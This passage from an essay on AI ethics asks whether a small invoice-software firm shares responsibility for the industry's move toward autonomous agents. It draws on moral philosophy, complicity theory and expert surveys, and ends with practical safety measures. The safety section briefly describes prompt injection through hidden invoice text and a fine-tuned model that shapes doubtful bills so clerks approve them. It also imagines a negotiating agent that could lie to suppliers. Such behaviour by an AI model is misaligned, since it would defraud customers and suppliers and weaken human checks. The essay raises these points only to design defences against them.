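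Whether the invoice firm slows the move therefore depends partly on which model its product runs on. Version 1, running on a small specialised model, may take a little business away from general agents. Version 3, running on a rented foundation model, probably doesn't, because the firm pays that model's maker for every negotiation the product carries out.

### What $500,000 buys

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November. If the invoice firm buys its model from OpenAI, its $500,000 is 0.001% of that. If OpenAI's progress is also proportional to its revenue, the firm pays for 0.001% of a year's progress, or about five minutes' worth.

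OpenAI might lose less than that figure if the firm closed, because most of the firm's customers might switch to a rival whose software uses the same model. This is called replaceability, meaning that if one firm did not act, another would probably do the same.

| What happens | Revenue OpenAI loses | Delay to a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| The firm closes and no rival takes its customers | $500,000 | About 5 minutes |
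| The firm closes and 80% of its customers move to a rival on the same model | $100,000 | About 1 minute |
| 10,000 such firms close and 80% of their customers still find such a rival | $1 billion | About a week |
| 10,000 such firms close and no rival takes their customers | $5 billion, or 10% of the total | About five weeks |

The last two rows differ because a firm is easier to replace when it closes alone. Its customers have plenty of alternatives, but if 10,000 firms close together, many of those alternatives close too. Multiplying one firm's minute by 10,000 therefore underestimates what the firms could do as a group.

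Progress is probably not proportional to revenue. According to Forlini, OpenAI's revenue of $50 billion was about 20% below its own expectations, a gap of roughly $12.5 billion, or the fees of 25,000 invoice firms. If spending followed revenue, OpenAI would have cut back, but it expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, more than it had planned, and a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion available. The revenue figure is also uncertain. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) describes a correction in October that was 40,000 times the invoice firm's annual fee.

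Anthropic also commits to spending money long before customers pay it. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) put its largely non-cancellable computing commitments at $518 billion in September. By early November, Sacra counted about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, with some payments due as late as 2045. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. Mowshowitz also reads its core business plan as using AI to improve AI. If so, its progress will depend more and more on what happens inside the company.

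There are also technical reasons to doubt that one firm's tool changes where the industry goes. Part of the fee the firm pays covers only the computing that answers its own requests, and extra spending on training brings diminishing returns.

All this suggests that five minutes is too high an estimate. It could be too low, mainly because investors treat revenue as a sign of what a company is worth. Forlini reports that OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round even after reducing its target valuation, and suggests slow growth as one possible reason. If investors respond to each dollar of revenue by adding several more, customers have more influence than their payments alone would give them. But even if the estimate is 100 times too low, the firm's fee moves a year's progress by less than nine hours.

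### Whether a minute counts

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that people reason badly about tiny contributions. One mistake is to credit each participant with an equal share of the total. If four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift, this method credits each with saving 25. But if a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people somewhere else, you should save the ten, since what matters is the difference you make. By the same reasoning, the one minute is a better figure for the invoice firm than the five.

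Parfit also thought it a mistake to ignore effects because they are small or imperceptible. He imagined 1,000 torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of 1,000 victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one button makes, but together the buttons leave them all in agony. Each torturer can truthfully say that nobody noticed what he did, but that hardly excuses him. Parfit also concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, but this is more about shared responsibility than about whether a single act makes a difference.

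A minute also adds up when it affects everyone, since one minute for each of 8 billion people is about 15,000 years. Bringing highly autonomous AI forward by a minute does a good deal of total harm if it will make people's lives worse, and as much good if it will make them better. The firm therefore can't judge from the size of the effect whether to regret it. This is a problem for the second premise, which requires both that the move toward autonomy is dangerous and that the firm speeds it up.

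Individual choices may affect a market only in large steps. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan considers a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 chickens. A customer who doesn't know whether their purchase will trigger an order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to be ordered, so the expected effect is one chicken, the same as if each purchase led the butcher to order one more.

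The same reasoning applies to the firm's fee. Suppose a model company will build a $10 billion data centre only if its revenue passes a certain level, and its revenue is equally likely to fall anywhere in a $10 billion range around that level. The firm's $500,000 then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of determining whether the data centre is built. Multiplying that chance by $10 billion gives an expected increase in spending of $500,000, the same amount the firm paid.

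Mark Budolfson objects in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019) that real supply chains contain buffers. He describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. Sales never come near that threshold, so someone who knows this has no reason to think that buying one more shirt matters. Likewise, if there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model company's revenue will end up in the range around its threshold, the expected effect of the firm's fee falls from $500,000 to $500.

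A buffer doesn't always make the effect smaller than average, since a purchase may come when the buffer has nearly run out. If the model company's revenue is certain to land within a $1 billion range around the threshold, the firm's fee has an expected effect of $5 million, ten times what it paid. The effect therefore depends on how much of the buffer is left. OpenAI's $130 billion looks like a very large buffer, but its trouble in raising $20 billion suggests that the buffer doesn't protect every decision.

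The economists F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk calculated in *Compassion by the Pound* (2011) that giving up an egg eventually reduces egg production by about 0.91 eggs, and that giving up a pound of beef reduces beef production by about 0.68 pounds. Budolfson could reply that such estimates come from large changes in demand and assume that a single purchase has a proportional effect, which is the point in dispute. The estimates are also a poor guide to AI, because an egg producer can adjust within months, whereas model companies sign contracts for computing power that run for years.

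Julia Nefsky argues that people can have a reason to act without showing that their act will, or even probably will, make a difference. In an earlier reply to Kagan, she argued that some collective harms have no triggering act. *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) proposes that an act can help bring about an outcome if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. In Parfit's example, thousands of people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will supply thousands of thirsty men. No single pint noticeably relieves anyone's thirst, but adding one helps as long as the cart might come up short, and stops helping once the cart is certain to be full.

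By this test, the firm's payments to OpenAI look close to superfluous, because it's hard to believe that OpenAI's next model might fail to appear partly for lack of invoice firms' fees. But customers might well never learn to expect approval steps and readable logs, partly because too few toolmakers provide them. A firm that builds these features is therefore helping in Nefsky's sense, even if nobody could detect its own product's effect on the general standard. A critic may still ask why this help matters if the outcome would have been the same without it. Nefsky answers that nobody can yet say it would have been, while the outcome is still open.

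### If somebody else would build it anyway

The estimate above assumed that a rival would take over 80% of the firm's customers. In *The future of AI is already written*, Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), apply the same idea to technology as a whole. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that physics and economics largely determine which technologies people develop, and in what order. They point out that different people often invent the same thing at the same time. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Societies with no contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When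 the Spanish reached Mexico, they found a civilisation with irrigation, currency and a tax bureaucracy.

They expect AI that replaces workers to win because it can work without people present. A cleaner with a vacuum can clean only the room they are in, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. A country that turned down this kind of growth would soon fall far behind. Societies have held back nuclear power, which had good substitutes, and human cloning, which would take decades to give anyone an advantage. But many countries built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute.

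Simultaneous invention is strong evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had been ill in February 1876, the telephone would have arrived at about the same time. It is much weaker evidence that the whole course of technology is fixed, because a list of things invented twice leaves out everything that was never invented. Drago notes in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. He also complains that the theory can't be proved wrong, because whenever people hold a technology back, the theory's defenders can say that the technology offered no decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues' treatment of cloning is open to this complaint, although they at least give a reason that doesn't depend on the outcome.

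Drago's main example of steering is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. He thinks tools that help people stay in work could follow the same path, and should be built now, while ordinary people still have money to spend on them. His argument is encouraging for governments and for the few researchers whom AI companies compete to hire, but less so for a 20-person invoice firm, because most members of a society can't steer an industry on their own, even if the society as a whole can.

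Drago also thinks that people who really believed in inevitability wouldn't need to recruit anyone, and Mechanize's essay ends by advertising for engineers. That isn't quite fair, because Barnett and colleagues hold that full automation is inevitable but that its timing can change, and they want it sooner because they expect large benefits, such as longer lives. But then they can't use replaceability as an excuse. If a new engineer brings full automation forward, that engineer makes a difference, and whether it is a good one depends on whether earlier automation is better.

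Their argument also leaves the details open. They say that many civilisations invented writing but used different materials, such as clay and bamboo, and they allow that it may be possible to delay or regulate a technology's use. *human agency at stake* similarly accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency. Software may soon pay most companies' bills whatever the invoice firm does, but that wouldn't guarantee that the software will ask a person before sending $5,000 to a new account, or that a supplier will be able to reach somebody when a negotiation goes wrong.

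The firm's rivals are not exact replacements for it on such details. If the firm closes out of conscience, 320 of its 400 customers will move to a rival whose product may have no approval step. If it stays in business and adds the step, people will see some of those 2.4 million bills a year before the money leaves the account.

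## Whether a firm shares responsibility without making a difference

The other half of the second premise is that the invoice firm might share responsibility because it takes part, even if its contribution to the industry's direction is negligible. Similarly, a getaway driver can hardly excuse himself by saying that the robbers had another driver ready.

This conflicts with two common assumptions, which Levine summarises in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* from a talk by Kutz, a philosopher. The assumptions are that a person is accountable for a harm only if their act made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled whether it happened. The members of a group can do serious harm together even when none of them meets either condition.

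### The problem of many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this problem in "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands" (1980). Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he observed, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson preferred to ask what each official did and knew. He argued that blaming whoever is at the top excuses subordinates who knew what they were doing, while blaming everyone equally ignores the difference between an official who pushed for a policy and one who argued against it.

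The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. The software contained errors, but the manufacturer had also left out the hardware safety locks used in earlier models and responded slowly to hospitals' reports. With so many causes, each person involved could blame someone else. Nissenbaum wanted a clearer standard of care for software makers, and strict liability for some of their products, so that someone would be accountable for failures.

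Better records would solve part of the problem. If version 2 pays a forged invoice, good logs may show whether the model misread the account number or the clerk approved the payment without looking. But records don't help when everyone already knows who did what. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, imagines three attackers who each stab a victim once. Any two of the wounds would kill, but no single one would. Each attacker can truthfully say that his wound wasn't enough to kill, and that the victim would have died without it. The invoice firm can say much the same about its fees, although the firm, unlike the attackers, intended no harm.

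### Taking part in a joint project

That difference in intention is crucial for Kutz, whose book *Complicity* (2000) is the starting point for most of this debate. Lawson explains that, on Kutz's view, people act together if each intends to do their part in achieving a shared goal. They needn't coordinate closely or want the goal for its own sake. Anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is then accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference" they make.

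Kutz's main case is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a difference to the destruction, and none controlled it. Kutz holds each airman accountable anyway, because each intended to do his part in the raid.

This account fits the 20 people at the invoice firm well. The tester who checks one screen of version 3 and the designer who words its emails intend to help release a product that negotiates by itself. If the product cheats suppliers, neither can escape responsibility by saying that the other 19 would have finished it anyway.

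Kutz's principle is much harder to apply to the firm's relationship with the rest of the industry. The firm wants a model that reads invoices cheaply, and its supplier wants revenue and a better model. Buyers and sellers don't usually share a goal in the way a bomber squadron does. A baker who buys flour, for example, doesn't join the miller's plan to build a second mill. Kutz accepts that this limits his principle. He says individual polluters aren't intentional participants in a collective act of pollution, and a firm that merely rents a model seems to be in the same position.

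Some toolmakers do share a goal with the industry. The startup Mechanize, for example, openly says it wants to automate the whole economy. The invoice firm would come closer to sharing such a goal if it joined its model supplier in a campaign promising offices that run without people.

*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* suggests that a person may also be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the organisation they work in. An engineer at a model company might fit that description, but the invoice firm probably doesn't, since it could change suppliers next month with little change to its business.

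Lawson thinks Kutz excuses too many people. He would replace intentional participation with knowing contribution, so that motorists share responsibility for climate change if they know their emissions add to a harmful total. By this standard, the invoice firm shares responsibility once its staff know they are helping to cause a harmful outcome. But Lawson limits the principle to what people actually know, leaving aside what they ought to know. This seems backwards, because a toolmaker who reads about AI risks would become responsible while one who avoids the subject would not.

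Lawson's example also relies on the doubtful claim that one car does no harm at all because nearby plants absorb its carbon dioxide. Each car still adds something to the total. If so, people may hold motorists responsible because each makes a small difference, and the example doesn't show that someone can be responsible without making any difference.

Another worry is that almost everybody contributes knowingly, even the clerk who uses version 1 and follows the news. Lawson replies that responsibility comes in degrees, using Kutz's example of a company that sells land mines to countries at war. The vice-president for sales has to promote the mines, perhaps by praising their destructiveness. An engineer has to make them work, while a shipping clerk only has to make sure packages arrive. Lawson concludes that people are more responsible the more their work requires them to treat the harmful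 result as if it were worthwhile in itself.

By this standard, the invoice software firm is more deeply involved in the industry's direction when it sells version 3 than when it sells version 1, even if both versions cost it the same in model fees. Accountants can buy version 1 without trusting software to run unattended. To sell version 3, the firm must persuade them to stop watching, so its success depends on people accepting more autonomy.

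### How complicit a small contributor can be

Other philosophers keep a closer link between complicity and causation. *Complicity (2017)* argues that ordinary causal accounts of criminal liability can handle the standard cases, though it leaves some room for complicity that rests on the relationship between two agents. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin also require a causal contribution in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), but it need only have been potentially essential to the wrong. They offer a formula for how blameworthy a contributor is:

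blameworthiness = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is how responsible the contributor is for their own act, which depends on whether they acted freely and knew what they were contributing to. B is the badness of the wrong that somebody else chiefly commits. C is the contribution, including how central it was, how close to the wrong, and how easy to reverse. S is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Lepora and Goodin don't claim anyone can measure these precisely, but invented numbers help show how the formula works. Suppose deceiving one supplier has a badness of 1, and the firm's contribution to a model company's work equals its 0.001% share of the revenue.

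| What the firm does | R | B | C | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly lets a customer use version 3 to deceive one supplier | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Pays a model company whose wrong is 1,000 times as bad | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Pays a model company whose wrong is 1,000,000 times as bad | 0.8 | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0 | 8 |

In the second row, the firm should worry far more about its customer than about its model supplier, while in the third it should worry more about the supplier. Even a tiny contribution can therefore still matter if the stakes are enormous. The formula also counts a shared purpose separately, so a firm that wants to remove people from every office is more blameworthy than one that doesn't, even if both pay the same fees.

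Complicity requires someone else to have done wrong, and it isn't clear who that is here. Selling a more autonomous model is legal, and many people think it does more good than harm. Perhaps a model company acts wrongly if it releases a system it has reason to think is dangerous. But the industry's move toward autonomy is a trend, not a wrongdoer. Lepora and Goodin's account works much better for the customer who deceives a supplier, because the firm can identify both the wrong and the wrongdoer, and can probably switch off the feature.

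Being complicit doesn't always mean one should stop. Lepora and Goodin discuss the camps in Zaire that held Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide. Some of the killers controlled the camps and took food meant for refugees. Some aid workers left because they didn't want to sustain the killers, while others stayed because people would starve if they left. Those who stayed may have been complicit and still have made the right choice. The invoice firm could defend staying in business in the same way, but only if it keeps the approval step that a rival might leave out.

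### Responsibility through social structures

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2005) asks who is responsible when there may be no wrongdoer. She argues that social processes can create obligations of justice between people who share no government. Her best-known example is the clothing trade, in which shoppers look for low prices, retailers compete and factory owners cut costs. Most of them follow the accepted rules, yet workers face terrible conditions and have few alternatives.

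Under Iris Marion Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes behind an injustice shares a responsibility to help remedy it. Young contrasts this with a liability model, in which we identify culprits by comparing their conduct with background conditions assumed to be acceptable. In her model, we examine those conditions themselves. Responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can discharge it only by acting together. For example, a shopper who owns a shirt from a sweatshop has a reason to join others in changing how the trade works, even though the shopper isn't guilty of running the sweatshop.

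Young offers four parameters to help people decide what to do. The first is power, meaning influence over the process. The invoice firm has a lot of influence over whether version 3 requires approval before it acts, and almost none over what model companies build. Privilege is how much someone benefits. The firm profits from automation, although its supplier profits more. Interest is how much someone has at stake in changing the process. Small suppliers have a stake because they need to be able to reach a person, and the firm has one because a general agent could put it out of business. Collective ability is the capacity to act through existing groups. If the firm belongs to a trade association, it could propose that all invoice software confirm payments to new accounts.

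Applying Young's model to AI stretches it, because she wrote about injustices that already existed, whereas the worst effects of autonomous AI are forecasts that many people dispute. Her model better fits a present problem, such as that of suppliers who depend on large customers and now have to argue with software.

Critics complain that the model spreads responsibility so widely that it guides nobody. If the invoice firm, its clerks, its customers and the customers' pension funds all share responsibility for the industry, telling the firm that it is responsible gives it very little guidance. Young's four parameters are meant to solve this, but Gunnemyr (2020) points out in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* that they determine what each responsible person should do, while participation in the process determines who is responsible.

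Gunnemyr concludes that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. A university whose researchers know how to test agents but have never sold one may have more power and collective ability than the invoice firm. If those determine who should act, it's unclear why the firm's participation matters. One possible answer is that taking part gives the firm its own reason to help, in addition to the reason any capable bystander has. That is plausible, but it makes participation only one consideration among several.

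Young didn't want to blame people who share a forward-looking responsibility, even if they ignore it. In her foreword to Young's posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that someone who ought to have acted last year and didn't is now at fault. If she is right, a toolmaker would be to blame for skipping easy steps it had good reason to take, even if it isn't to blame for how the industry developed.

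### Responsibility without fault

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, goes further in "Faultless Responsibility" (2016). He considers actions that are harmless by themselves but produce something good or bad when they interact. He proposes that every agent in the network that caused the result should by default bear full responsibility for it, whatever the agent intended, unless it can show that it wasn't involved. He thinks everyone should know this rule in advance, so that they have a reason to watch what the network is doing.

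Suppose the small supplier runs out of cash because 40 customers have all used version 3 to delay its payments. An investigator would find no one at fault. Floridi would still hold all 40 customers and the toolmaker responsible, and perhaps the model company, to get them to change how the network behaves. Strict liability similarly encourages a manufacturer to make safer products.

The obvious objection is that some of them couldn't have foreseen or prevented the result. A customer sees only its own negotiation. Holding it responsible for the other 39 seems unfair, and wouldn't do much good, because the customer still can't see them. Floridi could reply that he isn't assigning blame, but even without blame, a responsibility that someone can't fulfill is not much use.

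This objection is weaker when the firm makes it. The toolmaker is the one party that can see all 40 negotiations, unless its contracts forbid it from comparing customers' data. It could limit how many customers press the same supplier in one month. Floridi's approach is helpful here because it identifies a party that could act but might not otherwise have looked.

The objection is much stronger for the industry's direction. Floridi borrows partly from backpropagation, a method of training neural networks that adjusts each connection according to its effect on the error, so a connection with almost no effect hardly changes. If responsibility worked the same way, the invoice firm would bear very little for the whole industry and a great deal for the supplier. Floridi's default of full responsibility for everyone is simpler, but it ignores how much each party affected the outcome, and backpropagation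 works because it uses that kind of information.

### How engineers pass responsibility along

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022; journal version 2023) examines how people who build AI think about these questions. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers and others in related jobs in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The participants, all but one of them men, came from eight companies, ranging from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as from three universities and six open-source projects.

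Most of the engineers recognised that AI could do harm but thought someone else, usually elsewhere in the supply chain, should deal with it. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts. A programmer can use a module without knowing how it works inside, and its maker needn't know what the programmer will do with it. This is good engineering, since nobody could build a large system if they had to understand every line, but the engineers treated responsibility as if it could be divided in the same way.

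People who made general components were especially likely to think like this. One compared himself to a manufacturer whose equipment someone else had bought and used to make gun barrels. "I make a piece of equipment that makes pipe", he said, and he didn't know how he could stop the harm when he hadn't made the gun.

The comparison has some force for a supplier whose equipment has thousands of uses. It doesn't suit the invoice firm, which knows exactly what its software is for and whose money it moves. A toolmaker is more likely to place responsibility upstream, on the company that made the model. An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing parts did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, and he also thought that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

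Sometimes an engineer's work made it harder not to know how a system would be used. A team that used computer vision for quality control was asked to track garment workers. The client called it "object tracking", but one engineer watched the videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team quietly gave the project low priority until the client went away. Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds faces, into facial recognition, which identifies them. A determined user could still do it, but with more effort.

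Growth made this kind of attention harder. One participant knew all his current clients but doubted that he could keep track of 10,000 after a public release. The invoice firm has 400 customers, so it can still ask most of them whether they have turned off the approval step.

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people, some of whom they found through existing contacts, so the results can't establish how common these attitudes are. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when far fewer firms were building products on rented language models. More importantly, the interviews only show where engineers believed responsibility lay, and the engineers may sometimes have been right. A person making a module often lacks the authority and information to prevent misuse. Widder and Nafus don't expect everyone to foresee everything, and they suggest, among other things, that buyers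 and suppliers ask each other more questions.

### What 272 experts thought

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked AI risk specialists directly who is responsible. It used the Delphi method, which collects anonymous opinions over several rounds, and 272 experts from 37 countries took part. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025. In the second and third, participants saw the group's earlier ratings and some of the reasons behind them, and could change their answers. In total, 214 of the experts took part in all three rounds.

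They rated responsibility for 24 risks on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The definition of responsibility combined obligation (how far an actor should lead efforts against the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how much it causes or contributes to the harm).

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a later study of large companies, gives the mean ratings. "Specialised developers" make AI for particular applications or industries. "Deployers" put AI into products or services, for their own use or for customers. The invoice firm is arguably both.

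| Risk | General-purpose developers | Specialised developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Multi-agent risks (harm from AI systems interacting) | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Power centralisation | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The experts expected specialised developers to do roughly as much as makers of general models to address unreliable products and harmful interactions. They expected less of specialised developers on the industry's race, although the rating of 3.7 is still high. The ratings for multi-agent risks make sense in version 3, where the model company can't easily see how the 40 customers' negotiations combine.

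These averages don't show that a firm can be responsible without making a difference, because the definition of responsibility included causal influence and the experts gave a single rating for all three parts together. Suppose one expert thought that specialised developers deserved 5 for obligation, 4 for capability and 2 for influence, and another thought 2, 4 and 5. Both might have given the same overall rating, even though they disagreed about obligation and influence, the two parts that matter here.

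The definition of "specialised" that experts saw also didn't mention size, and the company study lists Tesla, Eli Lilly and JPMorgan Chase as examples. A participant who pictured Tesla, with its huge engineering staff and its cars on public roads, may have had good reason to choose a high rating. Nobody asked about a firm of 20 people, and a rating for the whole group may not apply to its smallest members.

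Survey participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the panel included 125 self-declared experts on misalignment but only 68 on competitive dynamics. People who choose to study these risks and volunteer for a long survey about them may also worry about them more than most of their colleagues do.

Even a perfect sample of experts couldn't settle by vote whether a firm should lead efforts against a risk, because that is a moral question. Saeri and colleagues themselves call disagreement about responsibility "largely normative". Experts do know more than most people about what specialised developers can do and how harm comes about, so their views are useful evidence on those points. The participants' analogies show how much they disagreed about responsibility. In a comment on discrimination, one compared AI to a knife and thought that users should carry more of the responsibility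 than the makers of general models. Another compared model developers to social media platforms, which this participant thought should bear most of the responsibility even though individuals share the false stories.

The ratings weaken a specialised developer's excuse that people in the field expect only model companies to think about harmful interactions between AI systems.

### From taking part to reasonable steps

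That leaves the third premise, that whoever takes part ought to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. A critic may accept everything so far and still think that governments and model companies should take those steps, because the invoice firm's share is so small.

The Delphi experts largely agree on who has primary responsibility, but that doesn't relieve everyone else of theirs. A restaurant has the main duty to prevent kitchen fires, but a diner who notices smoke should still tell somebody. Saeri and colleagues warn that shared responsibility can become an "accountability sink", in which nobody acts because everybody else might. They would leave the main responsibility with model developers and governments, and treat what others do as extra layers of protection. That division seems sensible for toolmakers too.

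Whether a step is reasonable depends partly on its cost and on what the firm can control. Suppose making version 2 confirm every new bank account would take $2,000 of a programmer's time. The firm should do this because of its own product's risks, whatever it thinks about the industry. Spending $300,000 to persuade a model company to slow down would be a poor use of money for a firm with so little influence, and Kutz, Young and Floridi do not show that the firm must do so.

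Responsibility for the industry's direction matters most for steps between these two. The firm might tell other toolmakers about a failure that its customers never noticed, ask its model supplier how the model behaves when nobody is watching, or turn down a customer who wants approvals removed to save a few minutes a day. A firm that cared only about satisfying its customers would have little reason to do these things. Taking part in the industry gives it a modest reason, strong enough to justify some staff time and the occasional lost sale but not to require it to risk going out of business.

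## What safety work a small toolmaker could be asked to do

According to the fourth premise, a small maker can take reasonable safety steps, and those steps work. To see whether such steps exist, suppose the invoice firm is about to build version 2, which pays the bills a clerk has approved.

### Version 2 from first sketch to release

The work starts with a list of hazards, which four people could write in a morning if one of them has worked in accounts. A fraudster could copy a real supplier's invoice and change the account number. The software could read $1,250.00 as $125,000, or pay the same bill twice because the supplier sent a reminder. An invoice could contain white text on a white background that instructs the model to mark the bill as checked, which security researchers call prompt injection. A thief could steal the credentials the firm uses to access its customers' bank accounts.

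The next step is to limit the damage if one of these things happens. The model can read bills and propose payments, while a separate, much simpler program holds the bank keys and pays only what a clerk has approved. A hidden instruction might then change what the model proposes, but it couldn't move money by itself. Payment limits help less. With a limit of $50,000 a day for each customer, a thief who reached all 400 customers could still take $20 million in a day. A one-day hold on payments to new accounts does more, because most thieves need a new account, and the hold gives the customer time to phone the supplier on a number it already has.

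The firm then has to test for errors, and a small test can miss rare ones. Suppose version 2 handles 3,000 test bills with no wrong payments. The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures. Here that limit is 1 in 1,000, or 2,400 wrong payments a year across the firm's 2.4 million bills. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the firm needs 300,000 bills with no wrong payments. That is only about six weeks of its customers' bills, and if its contracts allow, it can test version 2 on old bills that clerks have already corrected in version 1.

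The firm should also check whether version 2 can do well on its metric while defeating the purpose. If the metric is the share of bills that clerks approve without a correction, a designer could raise it by making the "approve all" button bigger. A model fine-tuned on clerks' approvals might learn to present doubtful bills in whatever way clerks tend to accept. In both cases the share would rise while clerks checked less. Counting how many forged test invoices get paid is a better measure, because nobody can improve it by making clerks less careful.

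Payments are hard to reverse, so a person should approve them. In January 2026, Singapore's government published guidance for companies that use AI agents, and Fintech News Singapore reports that it recommends human approval especially for irreversible actions such as payments. But IMDA, the agency that wrote it, accepts that continuous human oversight of agents becomes impractical at scale. For a clerk with 500 bills a month, the firm could let 470 routine ones go through in batches and show the other 30 one at a time, each with a reason, such as "this supplier's account number changed on Tuesday". The firm should also check regularly whether clerks still catch mistakes, which it can do by continuing to send the forged invoices after release.

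Logs should record what the model read, what it proposed, who approved it and how long they looked. The model's own explanation is less useful to save, because Reed and colleagues warn that a language model asked for its reasoning gives a plausible account with no necessary connection to the truth. Logs are useful only if someone looks at them. The firm can see patterns that no single customer can, such as one supplier's account number changing at nine customers on the same day. A programmer could build an automatic alert for this in a few days.

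Somebody must also be able to stop the product, for one customer or for all 400, and customers need a way to pay urgent bills by hand while it is stopped. The firm should practise stopping and restarting, because a system that restarts badly may pay a whole queue of bills twice. When something goes wrong, the firm should tell the affected customers the same day, warn the others if they could have the same problem, and send the model company an example if the model was at fault.

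The toolmaker has to repeat this work whenever it gives the tool more autonomy. Suppose customers ask for automatic payment of bills under $500. A forger who learns of the threshold could send each customer ten invoices for $495 and collect nearly $2 million in total. This hazard wasn't on the original list because a clerk used to see every bill. A simple rule would be to review the list before any change to the model, permissions, connections or approval threshold.

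### A short safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, such as paying bills of up to $10,000 for customers whose clerks check each new account and unusual amount individually. An illustration of the rest of the case, using invented results, could fit on one page.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't send money by itself | Only the payment program has the bank keys. Two programmers spent three days trying to make it pay an unapproved bill and failed | A thief could steal the payment program's keys |
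| Misreadings rarely cause wrong payments | A replay of 300,000 old bills produced no wrong payment, so the rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, or 24 a year | Old bills don't show how suppliers will design next year's invoices |
| Few forgeries get paid | Out of 200 invented forgeries, the software flagged 180 and clerks caught 12 of the other 20 | Real forgers may be better at it than the firm's staff |
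| One mistake can't cost much | Payments stop at $10,000, and new accounts wait a day | Customers may ask for a higher limit |
| The firm can stop the product quickly | In a drill, staff stopped all payments in four minutes | The drill took place on a weekday morning |

Eight of the 200 forgeries, or 4%, got past both checks. If one bill in 10,000 is forged, customers receive 240 forgeries a year and pay about ten of them, losing at most $100,000 in total. But the two checks aren't independent, since a forgery good enough to fool the software may also fool a clerk. If forgers improved and clerks caught only two of the 20 forgeries the software missed, customers would pay about 22 a year.

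Whether ten is "safe enough" depends on how many forged bills customers would pay without version 2. Ten is a clear improvement if the same customers paid 40 a year when clerks did everything, but if they paid five, the firm should keep working on version 2.

The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it want to release the product. The "weakest point" column helps a little, and it would help more if someone else filled it in. An accountant at a customer might do it in exchange for a discount. The case also covers only the stated use, so if a customer removes the approval step, it no longer shows that the product is safe.

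### Alignment work on a model somebody else trained

Alignment research is usually about how developers train a model, which the invoice firm doesn't do. But the firm chooses the product's goal, instructions, permissions and any fine-tuning data, and these partly determine whether the product does what people intend.

Version 2 needs little beyond the tests above, but version 3 needs a lot more because it writes to suppliers and could do better by lying to them. The firm could write down what the product must never do, such as inventing a rival quote, and then test the product on 500 made-up suppliers, including some who would give in only to a lie. Ordinary code could block any email that mentions a quote missing from the customer's records. The firm should also avoid rewarding the model for savings alone. It should repeat the tests whenever the model company releases an update, since the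 update may change how honestly the model behaves.

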